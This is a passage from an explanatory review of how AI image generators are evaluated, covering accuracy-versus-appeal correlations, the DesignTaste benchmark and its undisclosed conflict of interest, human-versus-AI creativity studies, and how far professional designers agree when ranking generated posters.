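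The three stages together give twelve pairs of averages for each kind of image. The correlation between adherence and appeal is about 0.85 for brand images and about 0.3 for ads. Adherence correlates more closely with usability, at about 0.94 for brand images and 0.84 for ads. This makes sense for commercial work, because an ad with the wrong product is useless, while one with the right product may still be dull. Part of the correlation for ads also comes from both scores rising over the three stages.

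Each average for the ad images comes from only five designers and six prompts, so one prompt that a generator handled badly can shift its score noticeably. Hopkins and colleagues also had each model answer a prompt only once, and they acknowledge that the small group limits the statistical strength of their results.

They interpret the ad image results to mean that designers used the three scales in order. A picture had to be usable to be considered, then adherence decided most of the ranking, and appeal decided between closely ranked pictures. The figures for the refinement stage are consistent with the usability requirement. Work that scored 5 for usability finished in the top two 84 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for work that scored 1. For product videos, the correlation between adherence and appeal was 0.58, so differences in adherence account for roughly a third of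 the variation in appeal (0.58 squared is about 0.34).

### Raising one score and watching the other

These comparisons are between generators that differ in many ways besides accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the same generator and change only the accuracy of its pictures. EPIC, a correction method that Mun and colleagues applied to the FLUX model, comes close to this.

EPIC turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements. After the generator makes a picture, object detectors and other tools mark each requirement as satisfied, uncertain or violated. If a detail is wrong, such as the colour of a bowl, EPIC edits the picture. If the layout is wrong, it usually generates a new picture from a reworded prompt. It stops when every requirement is satisfied or after 32 rounds of generating and editing, and takes about 14 rounds on average. This raised the prompt-level score on GenEval 2 from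 34 to 71.

Mun and colleagues then ran a blind test in which 25 volunteers compared 800 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, one by EPIC and the other by one of three rival methods or by the generator alone. Three volunteers judged each pair, choosing which picture looked better regardless of the prompt and which fitted the prompt better, with ties allowed. Counting a tie as half a win, EPIC won against the generator alone 51.3 per cent of the time on looks and 54.1 per cent on fit. After a correction for the number of comparisons, neither figure differed reliably from an even split, and nor did the results against the three rival methods.

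The volunteers judged pairs of pictures made from DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts that are more ordinary than GenEval 2's, such as "Five cars on the street". The average VQAScore on these prompts rose only from 0.856 to 0.896. This modest gain in measured accuracy brought no detectable gain in looks, and the volunteers hardly noticed the gain in accuracy either. The study did not test how they would judge the GenEval 2 pictures, where accuracy had doubled.

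EPIC's corrections may slightly reduce image quality. On GenEval 2, the pictures it finally chose had a higher average VQAScore than its first attempts, 0.88 against 0.83. But their score from Q-Align, a program that rates image quality without using the prompt, was slightly lower, at 4.79 out of 5 against 4.82. A designer probably wouldn't notice a difference that small.

Aiming only for beauty can reduce accuracy much more. Wu and colleagues tested three programs that rewrite a user's prompt, mainly to get a more stylish picture, with four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-dev. They used a model to check whether each picture showed what the user had originally requested. Accuracy averaged 78.4 per cent with the users' own prompts and 76.2, 74.6 and 53.5 per cent with the rewritten ones. The rewriters often added keywords unrelated to the request. However, one rewriter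 improved accuracy on Janus-Pro, the newest of the four generators.

Wu and colleagues' own rewriter first looks for what is missing from the picture, expands that part of the prompt, and then adds a few style words. It averaged 83.0 per cent, and they report that the pictures also scored higher for aesthetics. So the damage was avoidable, and came from rewriting every prompt for style without checking what had dropped out.

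### Averages and single pictures

A near-perfect correlation across 18 generators and a weak one across a handful of ads can both be true, because an average over 1,000 pictures hides what happens in each one. Suppose three invented generators make two pictures each, with marks out of 10:

| Generator | Careful picture | Striking picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accuracy 9, appeal 7 | accuracy 7, appeal 9 | 8 and 8 |
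| B | accuracy 6, appeal 4 | accuracy 4, appeal 6 | 5 and 5 |
| C | accuracy 3, appeal 1 | accuracy 1, appeal 3 | 2 and 2 |

The generators' average accuracy and average attractiveness have a correlation of 1. But within every generator, the more accurate picture is the less attractive one, which is a correlation of −1. Pooling all six pictures gives a correlation of 0.71, so you would still miss the conflict unless you separated the generators. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy when people assume that a pattern among group averages also holds for individuals.

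Real pictures are less extreme, but there is good reason to expect average accuracy and aesthetic scores to rise together, because weak generators make mistakes that lower both. A misspelled headline or a person with three arms is both inaccurate and ugly. The generators in the Alibaba study have aesthetic scores from 2.3 to 9.2, so many of them still make such mistakes. When these mistakes are rare, as with the four generators in the ad images, differences in quality more often come from composition or the choice of typeface, and a high accuracy score is little evidence that either is good.

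A ranking by accuracy will probably help the library avoid paying for a bad generator. Someone still has to look at the twenty posters the chosen generator makes, and the most accurate one may well be cluttered. Hopkins and colleagues have published their designers' ratings for each picture, so anyone could check how often this happens within each generator.

### Who writes the prompt

In the tests so far, every generator received the same prompt, but in practice the prompt writer's skill may affect accuracy and appeal differently. Juul's *Do Visual Designers Generate Better AI Pictures?* summarises an experiment in which students from a technical university and a design school worked from the same brief, for a "brutalist medieval castle". Experts from Mood Visuals, a company that took part in the study, rated the pictures for aesthetic quality and for how well they met the brief.

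The two groups' pictures were equally attractive, but the students with visual training met the brief better. They also used a larger vocabulary with more adjectives and tried more varied prompts. Juul calls them "much better" at the task but describes the study as small.

The generator gave everyone a similar level of polish, and training showed in whether the picture suited the job. This reverses the usual complaint that accuracy is now easy for generated graphics and taste is hard. But the experts were judging whether a picture suited the job, which is different from whether it followed the prompt. If a student asks for a castle and forgets to say that it should look brutalist, the generator can follow the prompt perfectly and still miss the brief. Tests such as GenEval 2 can't catch that failure because they start from a finished prompt.

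*Expertise elevates AI usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, with 49 people from outside the field. Each participant saw a reference picture and had two minutes and 30 words to prompt Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast older model. The first task was to get as close to the reference as possible, and the second was to get as far from it as possible. They then picked the best of four results. Artists did slightly better at both tasks. GPT-4o, writing prompts for the same tasks, matched people at copying and on average beat even the artists at moving away from the reference, though the best results in both tasks came from people.

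Here too, software scored each picture by measuring how similar it was to the reference. Nobody rated the quality of the pictures, so an artist's beautiful picture would have lost to a messy one that was less similar to the reference. The word limit may also have hidden some of what artists can do, since they normally get to see a result and try again if they dislike it.

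## Generated pictures compared with professional work

To judge generated graphics against professional work, evaluators need a reference work, which is a human-made design for the same brief. Reference works are hard to use because clients rarely publish their briefs. *DesignTaste*, a November 2026 benchmark built on prize-winning designs, is probably the most direct comparison so far. Three other studies compare human and AI work in different ways, all with older generators.

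### Six generators against 403 prize-winning designs

Chen and colleagues took 100 posters from 100 Beste Plakate 2025, a competition that picks the best posters from Germany, Austria and Switzerland without ranking them. The other 303 works come from the 2026 ADC Annual Awards and fall into 20 categories, including packaging, books, branding, illustration and photography. The team began with 333 ADC winners but dropped 30 because at least one generator's content filter had blocked their briefs.

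Six generators each made one picture per brief: Sunburst, Flare, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Pro, OpenAI's earlier GPT Image 2, and ArtArk, a design product from a Chinese company. The team represented each human work with the first image on the award's web page, which could be the whole design, a detail or a frame from a film.

OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, a general AI model that can interpret pictures, then marked all 2,821 images one at a time. It received each picture with its brief, but not the maker's name, the file name or any mention of the award. It wrote a sentence to justify each of its five marks. The results below come from subtracting one total from another, because the model never compared a generated poster directly with the winning one.

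| Source | Posters, average | Posters, above / below the winner | ADC, average | ADC, above / below the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 78.3 | | 80.3 | |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 57 / 35 | 80.7 | 148 / 141 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 23 / 66 | 79.7 | 122 / 163 |
| GPT Image 2 | 75.1 | 18 / 75 | 79.5 | 118 / 168 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 20 / 70 | 77.0 | 86 / 199 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 13 / 77 | 78.1 | 98 / 196 |
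| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 12 / 82 | 72.6 | 37 / 259 |

Every generator except ArtArk scored lower on average than the winners on both sets. Sunburst trailed the winning posters by an average of only 2.4 points, but it outscored the winner on just 23 of the 100 briefs. On the ADC briefs, it outscored a prize-winner two times in five.

All six generators scored below the winners for originality on both sets. On the posters, the winners averaged 7.72 for originality and the generators between 6.15 and 7.14. But all six scored higher than the winning posters on visual organisation, the mark for layout, averaging between 7.59 and 8.29 compared with the winners' 7.01.

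### How much originality should count

The overall result depends heavily on the weight that originality carries. These are the average marks for the winning posters and for Sunburst, the best of the generators apart from ArtArk:

| Quality | Weight | Winning posters | Sunburst | Effect on Sunburst's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveying the theme | 2 | 8.04 | 8.09 | +0.10 |
| Originality | 3 | 7.72 | 6.36 | −4.08 |
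| Visual organisation | 1.5 | 7.01 | 8.12 | +1.67 |
| Colour and style | 2 | 8.23 | 8.08 | −0.30 |
| Coherence of details | 1.5 | 8.04 | 8.16 | +0.18 |

The weights add up to 10, so multiplying each mark by its weight and adding the results gives a total out of 100. The winners' total is 2 × 8.04 + 3 × 7.72 + 1.5 × 7.01 + 2 × 8.23 + 1.5 × 8.04 = 78.275, and Sunburst's is 75.84. Sunburst loses about 4 points to the winners on originality and gains back less than half of that on layout.

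If all five qualities count equally, the winners score 78.1 and Sunburst 77.6, which removes about four fifths of the gap. On the ADC briefs, equal weights reverse the order, with 80.2 for the winners, 80.3 for GPT Image 2 and 80.4 for Sunburst. These leads are too small to show that the generators are better designers, but the winners' narrow lead over the best OpenAI models on the ADC briefs exists only if originality counts for somewhat more than the other qualities.

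How much originality should count depends on the job. If the library gave it a tenth of the marks and kept the other weights in proportion, Sunburst would beat the winning posters by 0.8 points. If an arts festival gave it half the marks, Sunburst would be 5.6 points behind. Chen and colleagues drew their criteria from those of established design awards, but they chose the 30 per cent weight for originality themselves.

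The marks are also coarse. The paper gives totals for eight sample briefs, covering forty generated pictures if ArtArk's are excluded. Half of the forty scored either 74 or 77. A design gets 77 if it has a 7 for originality and an 8 for everything else, and 74 if the originality mark drops to 6. Other marks can produce the same totals, but the averages fit this pattern. Much of the benchmark probably depends on whether the judge gave an idea a 6, a 7 or an 8.

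### Why prize-winning posters scored lowest on layout

Layout is the winners' weakest quality, which is odd because it is a large part of a poster designer's craft. This is possibly because the judge favours conventional layouts. The competition's winners include experimental posters, and deliberately breaking the usual hierarchy can look like a mistake. The scoring instructions warn against preferring "conventional taste by default", but nobody checked whether the warning worked.

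The poster for Vienna's swimming parade shows how far the judge and the competition could differ. The winning poster scored 67, four of the generators scored 74, and ArtArk scored 82.5. Even Seedream, usually the weakest, scored 69.5. Chen and colleagues attribute ArtArk's score on this brief to the arrangement of its main elements, consistent colour and clear typographic hierarchy. Without designers' opinions on both posters, it is unclear whether the winner's lower score reflects a real weakness or a good idea that the judge failed to credit.

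The generators may also have had less text to fit in. The instructions for writing the poster briefs leave out credits, schedules and locations unless these define the task, and the instructions to the generators forbid inventing dates, venues or sponsors. A real festival poster usually has to include all of these. The library's poster would be much easier to lay out without the date and closing time, but it wouldn't tell people when to come. A fairer test would give the generators every line of text from the original poster and require them to use it.

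The layout advantage almost disappears on the ADC briefs. Sunburst averages 8.14 there and the winners 8.10, while Flare, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream all score below the winners. But on those briefs the visual organisation mark instead measures how well the work uses its medium, so the change doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When one picture stands for a whole design

The ADC results vary a lot by category, and most categories are small. All six generators trailed the winners in packaging (32 briefs), illustration (33) and lettering (28). In packaging, even ArtArk was 3.1 points behind. But on 14 architecture and interior briefs, every generator except Seedream beat the winners by 2 to 4 points, and on four interactive briefs the same five led by 7 to 10 points.

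Each award winner was represented only by the first image on its award page, and a single still picture can't fully show a building or an interactive exhibit. The generators made each picture specifically to answer the brief, and their imaginary buildings didn't have to be structurally sound. These differences probably explain much of the generators' lead in those categories. In illustration, where the picture is the finished work, the winners kept their lead.

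Photography is an exception. Four of the six generators scored slightly above the winners on the 26 photography briefs, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. This fits the test Rebules reported, in which GPT Image 2 was competitive with real photographs.

The reference works may not all have been made entirely by people either. Thirteen of the ADC briefs come from categories named after AI or an AI product. Without them, the winners' lead over Sunburst grows slightly, from 0.64 to 0.71 points.

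### The company behind the top generator

ArtArk's first place needs more caution than the other results because two people who run the company behind it appear to have helped write the benchmark paper. 中华网's *拿下四项第一的ArtArk，背后是两个清华人* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news site, names Li Jiaxiang as the company's chief executive and Chen Zhou as its chief technology officer. Chen Zhou also runs a research centre at Tsinghua University's institute in Shenzhen. The first author of *DesignTaste* is Zhou Chen and one of its two corresponding authors is JiaXiang Li, both at that institute. The benchmark's code is on an account called ArtArk-AI.

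The people who designed the test almost certainly run the company whose product won. The paper does not mention this, and describes the six generators only as "leading commercial text-to-image models". A team can favour its own product without meaning to, for example by choosing instructions that suit a generator it has spent months improving.

ArtArk's quality has some outside support. According to 中华网, it also came first among 38 generators in a blind public vote in November, which drew about 751,000 votes and was run by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation. The vote included no human work, so it is not evidence that ArtArk beats prize-winning designers. ArtArk's lead over those designers also depends on how the criteria are weighted, and disappears if originality counts for more than about 43 per cent on the posters or 36 per cent on the ADC briefs. 中华网 reports that the company plans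 to publish ArtArk's model weights, which would let others repeat the comparison.

A company selling a design product benefits from a table in which its rivals, but not its own product, score below award winners, so this conflict of interest applies in part to the low scores of the other five generators. The most trustworthy result is that ArtArk scored lower than the winners for originality, because the authors had no commercial reason to want it. ArtArk scored 7.14 against the winners' 7.72 on the posters, and 7.58 against 8.02 on the ADC briefs.

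### One model wrote the briefs and marked the work

The same model, gpt-6.1-sol, wrote the briefs and marked the pictures, so one mistake can count twice. For example, if a winning poster depends on a visual pun that the model misses, the model may leave the pun's subject out of the brief, then miss the pun again when marking and give the poster a low score for originality. The generators, meanwhile, work from exactly that brief. Using different models for the briefs and the marks would reduce this risk, as would having designers do either job.

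The researchers revised some briefs by hand when the automatic checks couldn't resolve a problem. Without the 14 revised poster briefs, the winners' lead over Sunburst grows from 2.4 points to 2.8, so these revisions don't explain why the generators fell short.

No designer judged any of the pictures. Chen and colleagues used a model instead, citing the cost and subjectivity of using designers. They also cite reproducibility, because other researchers can run the same model with the same instructions. They have published the instructions and the data. Their choice is understandable, since each of the 2,821 pictures needed five marks.

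But they could have learned a great deal from a much smaller human test. Five designers could each choose between the winning poster and Sunburst's for all 100 poster briefs, making 500 choices in total, far fewer than Mun and colleagues collected from volunteers. Reproducibility doesn't replace a check against people, because repeating a biased measurement gives the same biased answer. Chen and colleagues list evaluation by designers and generating each picture more than once as next steps.

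### Drawings that start from an abstract shape

People did judge the pictures in a study from Barcelona and Vienna, although the task was further from paid design. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared drawings by 27 visual artists, 26 non-artists and an image generator, all starting from the same 12 abstract shapes. According to the study's 2025 preprint, participants looked at each shape for 45 seconds, listed what it made them imagine, and chose one idea to draw around the shape in no more than two minutes.

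The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023. They trained it further on the participants' own drawings so that its output would also look like quick pencil sketches, and they supplied the shape to guide each picture. In one version of the test, the prompt included an idea from a participant's list, as in "Children monochromatic whale drawing". In the other, the prompt was the same but left out the idea.

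The final set had 1,000 drawings. Each of 255 online raters scored 120 of them from 1 to 7 for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, without knowing that some came from a generator. The artists' drawings scored highest. For combined creativity, the non-artists' drawings scored 0.35 lower than the artists', the generator's drawings with human ideas 0.43 lower, and its drawings without human ideas 0.83 lower. The difference between the non-artists and the generator with human ideas fell just short of statistical significance.

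Every drawing in this design is a rough sketch, which removes the polish that usually helps generated pictures and leaves mostly the idea to judge. Giving the generator a human idea cut the gap between it and the artists by about half. That is good evidence for Gwern's argument that the maker's contribution matters, at least for this generator. The result also agrees with the low originality marks in *DesignTaste*, although GPT-4o did not reproduce the human raters' ranking when it rated the same drawings without examples to learn from.

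The version without human ideas was a hard test for the generator. It received a shape and a prompt for a children's drawing in one colour, but wasn't asked to work out what the shape might be, which the human participants had 45 seconds to do. A newer generator that works like a chatbot could list ideas for a shape before drawing, much as the participants did. Rondini and colleagues say they tested only Stable Diffusion because they couldn't retrain closed commercial models in the same way. The artists were also fairly early in their careers, with an average age of 25 and about six years of practice.

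The Computer Vision Center, one of the institutes that ran the study, overstated the findings in *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research*, which announced that in image generation "AI creativity is a myth". The study tested one 2023 model, so it can't support a claim about all image generators, and that model matched non-artists once it had an idea to work with.

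### Professional artists as prompt writers

Seli, Ragnhildstveit and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Brush*, compared pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made from prompts by professional artists, novice artists and the chatbot ChatGPT-4. Overall, the 299 people who rated the pictures for creativity gave the highest ratings to those from the professionals' prompts, followed by the chatbot's and then the novices'.

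Part of the explanation may be semantic distance, a measure of how far apart in meaning the ideas in a text are. A prompt for a library as the last lit ship in a dark harbour has more semantic distance than one for a library with shelves and readers, because it combines things that don't usually go together. The professionals' prompts had the greatest semantic distance and the novices' the least, matching the order of the creativity ratings.

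The experiment included no human-made pictures, so it doesn't show how DALL-E 3 compares with a professional illustrator. It does suggest that professionals get better results from a generator than beginners do, which agrees with Juul's summary, where visual training helped the pictures suit the brief. But the raters scored creativity, and a very creative picture of a ship in a harbour might still not make clear to the library's residents what the poster is about.

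The study used DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT-4, which both date from 2023. ChatGPT-4 already wrote better prompts than novice artists, so today's chatbots may well be closer to the professionals' level, but the study can't show whether they are.

### A comic strip in three panels

*Comparing Human and AI Performance in Visual Storytelling* (Önal, Sariel and colleagues, 2025) has the shortest-lived result. The researchers wrote instructions for recreating a three-panel strip from Ernie Bushmiller's American newspaper comic *Nancy*, a strip that a well-known book on comics analyses panel by panel. In it, a boy soaks other children with a water gun. A girl sees him, and in the last panel she waits with a garden hose hidden behind her while he walks towards her with a smirk. The instructions called the two characters X and Y so that neither people nor generators would recognise them.

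Three students with basic art training, who didn't know the comic strip, each drew one version. The researchers chose the four best results from many attempts with Leonardo.Ai, a custom-trained model and DALL-E. They judged the strips themselves, knowing which were AI-generated. The generated strips looked more professional, but the generators struggled to tell a story across panels. All three students' strips told the story, with small details that added to it.

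Small details matter a great deal in this kind of work. Önal and colleagues show two versions of a cartoon about children reading their sister's diary. The versions are almost identical except for the children's eyes, but the children seem to have found the diary by accident in one and to have gone looking for it in the other. Checking only that the children and the diary are present would miss this difference.

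The study is more a demonstration than an experiment, because it covered only seven strips and the researchers were also the judges. It compares generators with students, so it doesn't show how far the generators are from a professional like Bushmiller. The tests took place in 2024. According to a note in the paper, the version of ChatGPT released in March 2025 made much better strips from the same instructions, with only minor faults in facial expressions. Nano Banana Pro made its webcomic for Willison less than a year after that release.

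### Pictures that have to be correct

None of these tests measured whether a picture was accurate. Accuracy is the main requirement for scientific and medical illustration, and here professional work may instead be better than generated work. A generator could draw a heart with better lighting and clearer colours than a medical illustrator's but connect a vessel to the wrong chamber. People without medical training would probably still prefer it in a blind comparison.

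The health categories in *DesignTaste* show how such an error could go unnoticed. The marks covered only how well the visible design worked, and no doctor checked what it showed. ArtArk, Sunburst, Flare and GPT Image 2 all outscored the winning works on the three pharmaceutical briefs and the five health and wellness briefs. Eight briefs are far too few for a conclusion, and most design for health companies is not anatomical drawing. A fair blind comparison of medical pictures would need specialists to count the errors and ordinary viewers to rate the clarity, with separate scores.

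Scientific posters allow a different solution, because their figures already exist in the research paper. Chen and colleagues describe PosterHarness, a 2026 benchmark by Tianyi Yang and colleagues, in which the generator designs the poster but leaves blank spaces for the figures. An ordinary program then places the figures in those spaces, so the generator never redraws a graph.

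## How far professional designers agree with one another

Chen and colleagues had a model score their posters partly because they thought designers' verdicts were subjective. Researchers can measure how subjective by showing several designers the same pictures and counting how often they agree. If designers agreed no more often than chance, "good enough for a designer" would be a meaningless standard. If they always agreed, one designer would be enough to test a generator. The results so far are between the two but much closer to chance, which limits how well anyone can predict the next designer's verdict.

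### Five designers rank four posters

Suppose five designers each rank four posters for the library, from best to worst:

| Designer | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 3 | C, B, A, D |
| 4 | A, D, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |

Four posters make six pairs. Kendall's tau compares two designers by counting the pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders:

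tau = (same − opposite) / 6

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. Designers 1 and 2 disagree about A and B and about C and D, but agree on the other four pairs, so their tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Designers 3 and 4 agree only that A beats D, so their tau is −0.67. The average tau over all ten pairings of the five designers is 0.13.

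The majority share is the fraction of designers who sided with the majority on a given pair of posters. All five prefer A to D, a share of 1. Four prefer A to C and four prefer B to D, a share of 0.8 for each pair. The other three pairs split 3 to 2, or 0.6. The average is 0.73, which is only slightly higher than the 0.69 that five people voting at random would average. The lowest possible share with five voters is 0.6.

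Kendall's W is calculated from rank totals. Poster A came first three times, second once and third once, for a total of 8, while B has 11, C has 14 and D has 17. W is the spread of these totals as a fraction of the spread if everyone agreed. The squared distances from the average total of 12.5 add up to 45, compared with 125 for five identical rankings, so W is 45/125, or 0.36. For five judges ranking at random, W averages 0.2.

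In this example the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, which is consistent. But majority preferences can also form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each designer's ranking is consistent. Suppose two designers rank three posters A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2, so the group has no favourite.

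### Ten designers and nine criteria

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected rankings of this kind from ten professional graphic designers. The May study is a joint project of the company Lica World and the freelance network Contra, and is separate from *DesignTaste*. The designers worked in eight countries, had 4 to 10 years of experience and earned about $90 an hour. For each prompt, such as a request for a poster, flyer, logo or slide, they compared images from FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite without knowing which model had made each one.

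One group of five received prompts that described the desired style, and judged overall preference plus four aspects of craft. The other five received prompts that described the layout and contents, and judged overall preference plus three kinds of accuracy. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts.

| Criterion | Group | Average tau | Prompts with a cycle, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text rendered correctly | Contents | 0.224 | 5 |
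| Elements in the right places | Contents | 0.182 | 12 |
| Overall preference | Contents | 0.163 | 12 |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 12 |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 10 |
| Colours as requested | Contents | 0.144 | 9 |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 7 |
| Typographic craft | Style | 0.119 | 6 |
| Colour harmony | Style | 0.103 | 11 |
| Random rankings | | 0 | about 17 |

The designers agreed more than chance can explain on every criterion, but not by much. A tau of 0.224 means that two designers chose the same picture about 61 per cent of the time. For colour harmony, the figure was 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. Over all nine criteria, the five designers were unanimous on 17 per cent of the pairs, split 4 to 1 on 36 per cent and split 3 to 2 on 47 per cent. Random voting would produce 6, 31 and 63 per cent respectively.

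Designers agreed more about whether the text was correct than about whether the type was well set. A different group judged each question, using different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. But agreement on overall preference was almost the same in both groups, so they are probably comparable.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on older data, always with five people and four items. Average tau was 0.144 for people ranking sushi, 0.216 for people rating films, and 0.302 for people comparing generated pictures for general quality. The average in *TASTE* is 0.152, so designers agree about posters roughly as much as people agree about sushi. The comparison with general image quality is less fair because those pictures came from generators of 2023 or earlier, whose output probably varied more, which makes ranking easier, as it did in Rebules's test. Low agreement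 can mean that judges have different standards or that the pictures are about equally good, and tau doesn't show which.

Zhu and colleagues treat the average majority share, 74 per cent, as the ceiling for predicting the panel's verdict. But this figure counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, so even random voters reach 62.5 per cent. A stricter calculation from the vote splits compares each designer with only the other four and counts a 2–2 tie as half a match. On this measure, a designer agrees with the others' majority about 60 per cent of the time. If the library hires one designer to choose between two good posters, it should expect a panel of four others to back the choice about three times in five.

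### Weak shared taste or rival camps

An average tau of 0.15 could come from designers who share a faint preference, or from groups of designers with firm but different preferences. Zhu and colleagues used cycles to distinguish these two possibilities. If all designers lean towards the same order and stray from it at random, then when majorities prefer A to B and B to C, a majority will usually prefer A to C as well. A cycle appears only when several people happen to stray in the right combination. If there are several groups with unrelated orders, a different combination of groups forms the majority for each pair, as in the example with three rankings, and cycles should be more common than chance.

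The designers' rankings produced a cycle on about 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 21 per cent for random rankings. The rate was below chance on all nine criteria, and on four of them the gap was large enough individually to rule out luck. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with personal noise on top, and are not split into rival camps.

*TASTE* gives good evidence that designers share a weak common order, but its case that they don't split into camps is less complete than it suggests. Two camps can't produce a cycle on their own, because the larger one wins every pair. If three designers rank the posters A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A, every vote is 3 to 2 and there are no cycles. The average tau would then be −0.2, so the positive figures in *TASTE* do rule out two camps with opposite rankings. But two camps that reject the same bad posters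 and disagree about the good ones would also give a positive tau and few cycles.

In the style group, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same person on all five criteria. The contents group had a similar outlier on three of its four criteria. So each group seems to have had one unusual member rather than a split into two camps. But five people are too few to show whether that member was careless, had odd taste, or held views that are common among designers elsewhere.

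### Twenty designers and phone screens

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) recruited a larger panel for *DesignPref* through a university mailing list and online platforms. Twenty designers with at least a year of professional experience each compared the same 600 pairs of phone-app screens. Two general AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the screens as code, so the study is related to image generation but does not test it directly.

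Two designers chose the same screen 62.4 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues report this as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The designers disagreed 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For evenly balanced choices between two options, alpha equals tau, so these designers agreed slightly more than those in *TASTE* did on the criterion with the highest agreement.

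Agreement was 72 per cent on forms, which have a clear main task, but between 54 and 57 per cent on login pages and media players. It fell when designers were asked how much better one screen was, with alpha dropping to 0.10. One designer used the "much better" options for fewer than 1 choice in 100 and another for 94 in 100, so average scores on such a scale would partly reflect how readily each designer chose those options.

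### Questions with a right answer

The paper on Contra's earlier benchmark, in which professionals scored ads and brand images, argues that designers converge on what they can check and diverge on taste. The ad results fit this claim: Kendall's W rose from 0.345 at ideation to 0.436 at mockup and 0.549 at refinement, as the designers turned to details such as typography and contrast. Agreement was about the same as in the library example at ideation and clearly stronger by refinement, though the panel was small.

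By contrast, designers agreed less at later stages about web landing pages, which AI models wrote as code. W fell from 0.484 at ideation to 0.293 at mockup, and recovered only to 0.333 at refinement. By then all four models were making acceptable pages, and designers increasingly gave personal reasons for their rankings. Agreement seems to depend on whether some of the work still has visible faults.

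The benchmark also gives a separate alpha for each model, and these vary erratically. For brand images at mockup, FLUX.2 Max had an alpha of 0.77 and Nano Banana Pro had 0.04, even though it took half of the first places. For landing pages at ideation, where W was high, all four alphas were close to 0. This is probably because a single model's alpha measures whether designers agree about which of its own outputs are better, and the outputs of a model that nearly always does well differ little in quality. The alphas are therefore poor evidence on whether designers rank the models alike.

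Designers agree almost completely when a question is narrow enough. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) had two professional designers check generated designs independently. They agreed 96 per cent of the time on whether two pictures showed the same subject, and 93 per cent on whether a set of designs was consistent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 and 0.89 respectively.

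Designers can disagree even on questions that sound factual. The designers in *TASTE* also flagged pictures for hallucinations, meaning content that wasn't in the prompt or that had changed from what was intended. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. One designer reported major hallucinations in 3 per cent of pictures and another in 26 per cent, though most of the disagreement was between "none" and "minor".

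The way the question was asked may also explain why tau for correct text is only 0.224, even though spelling is either right or wrong. Designers had to pick one poster from every pair, even when both spelled everything correctly. The instructions also asked whether the type suited the brief, which is partly a matter of taste. Asking whether the text on each poster was correct, yes or no, would probably have produced much higher agreement, and would be more useful to a library that needs the date on its poster to be right.

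### Noise or taste

The researchers who built Contra's benchmark think, like Krea, that developers should fix whatever people agree is wrong and let users steer the rest. They reject the view that the remaining disagreement is noise, caused by tired judges or nearly equal posters, that can be reduced by asking more people and averaging their answers. Zhu and colleagues, who also worked with Contra's designers, recommend a single model of shared preference that gives more weight to the pairs on which designers agree.

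Averaging does work, up to a point. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five rankings in the library example have an average correlation of 0.2. That gives a reliability of 0.56 for five judges and 0.83 for twenty. A panel of twenty designers could therefore produce a fairly stable ranking of generators even though pairs of them barely agree on average.

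Averaging judges' scores helps only if the judges agree to some extent, however. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), eight judges scored architecture students' designs after a short briefing but no practice ratings. The reliability of their average score was 0.16 in one phase and 0.21 in the other, which implies a correlation between two judges of about 0.02 or 0.03.

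Average ratings can also be stable when individual tastes differ. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 young women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then repeat the ratings a week later. Half of the women rated by their own taste and half by what they thought others would like. For the artworks, the correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2, but each group's average ratings were highly reliable, at 0.92. Each woman's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with her own from a week earlier. Most of the disagreement was stable personal taste. Among the women rating by their own taste, it accounted for about three quarters of the variation that wasn't error for artworks and a little over a third for faces.

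The participants were mostly psychology students looking at abstract paintings, so the proportions may differ for designers judging a poster made for a practical purpose. Still, *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, a review of such research, reports that personal differences commonly explain at least half the variation in aesthetic judgments.

Peng and colleagues found signs of the same thing among designers. Thirteen of their twenty designers explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the panel almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in view. Some trusted light, neutral colours, while others found dark ones more premium. They disagreed about decorative pictures and how strongly a screen should push one main action. A designer could plausibly hold these preferences from one job to the next.

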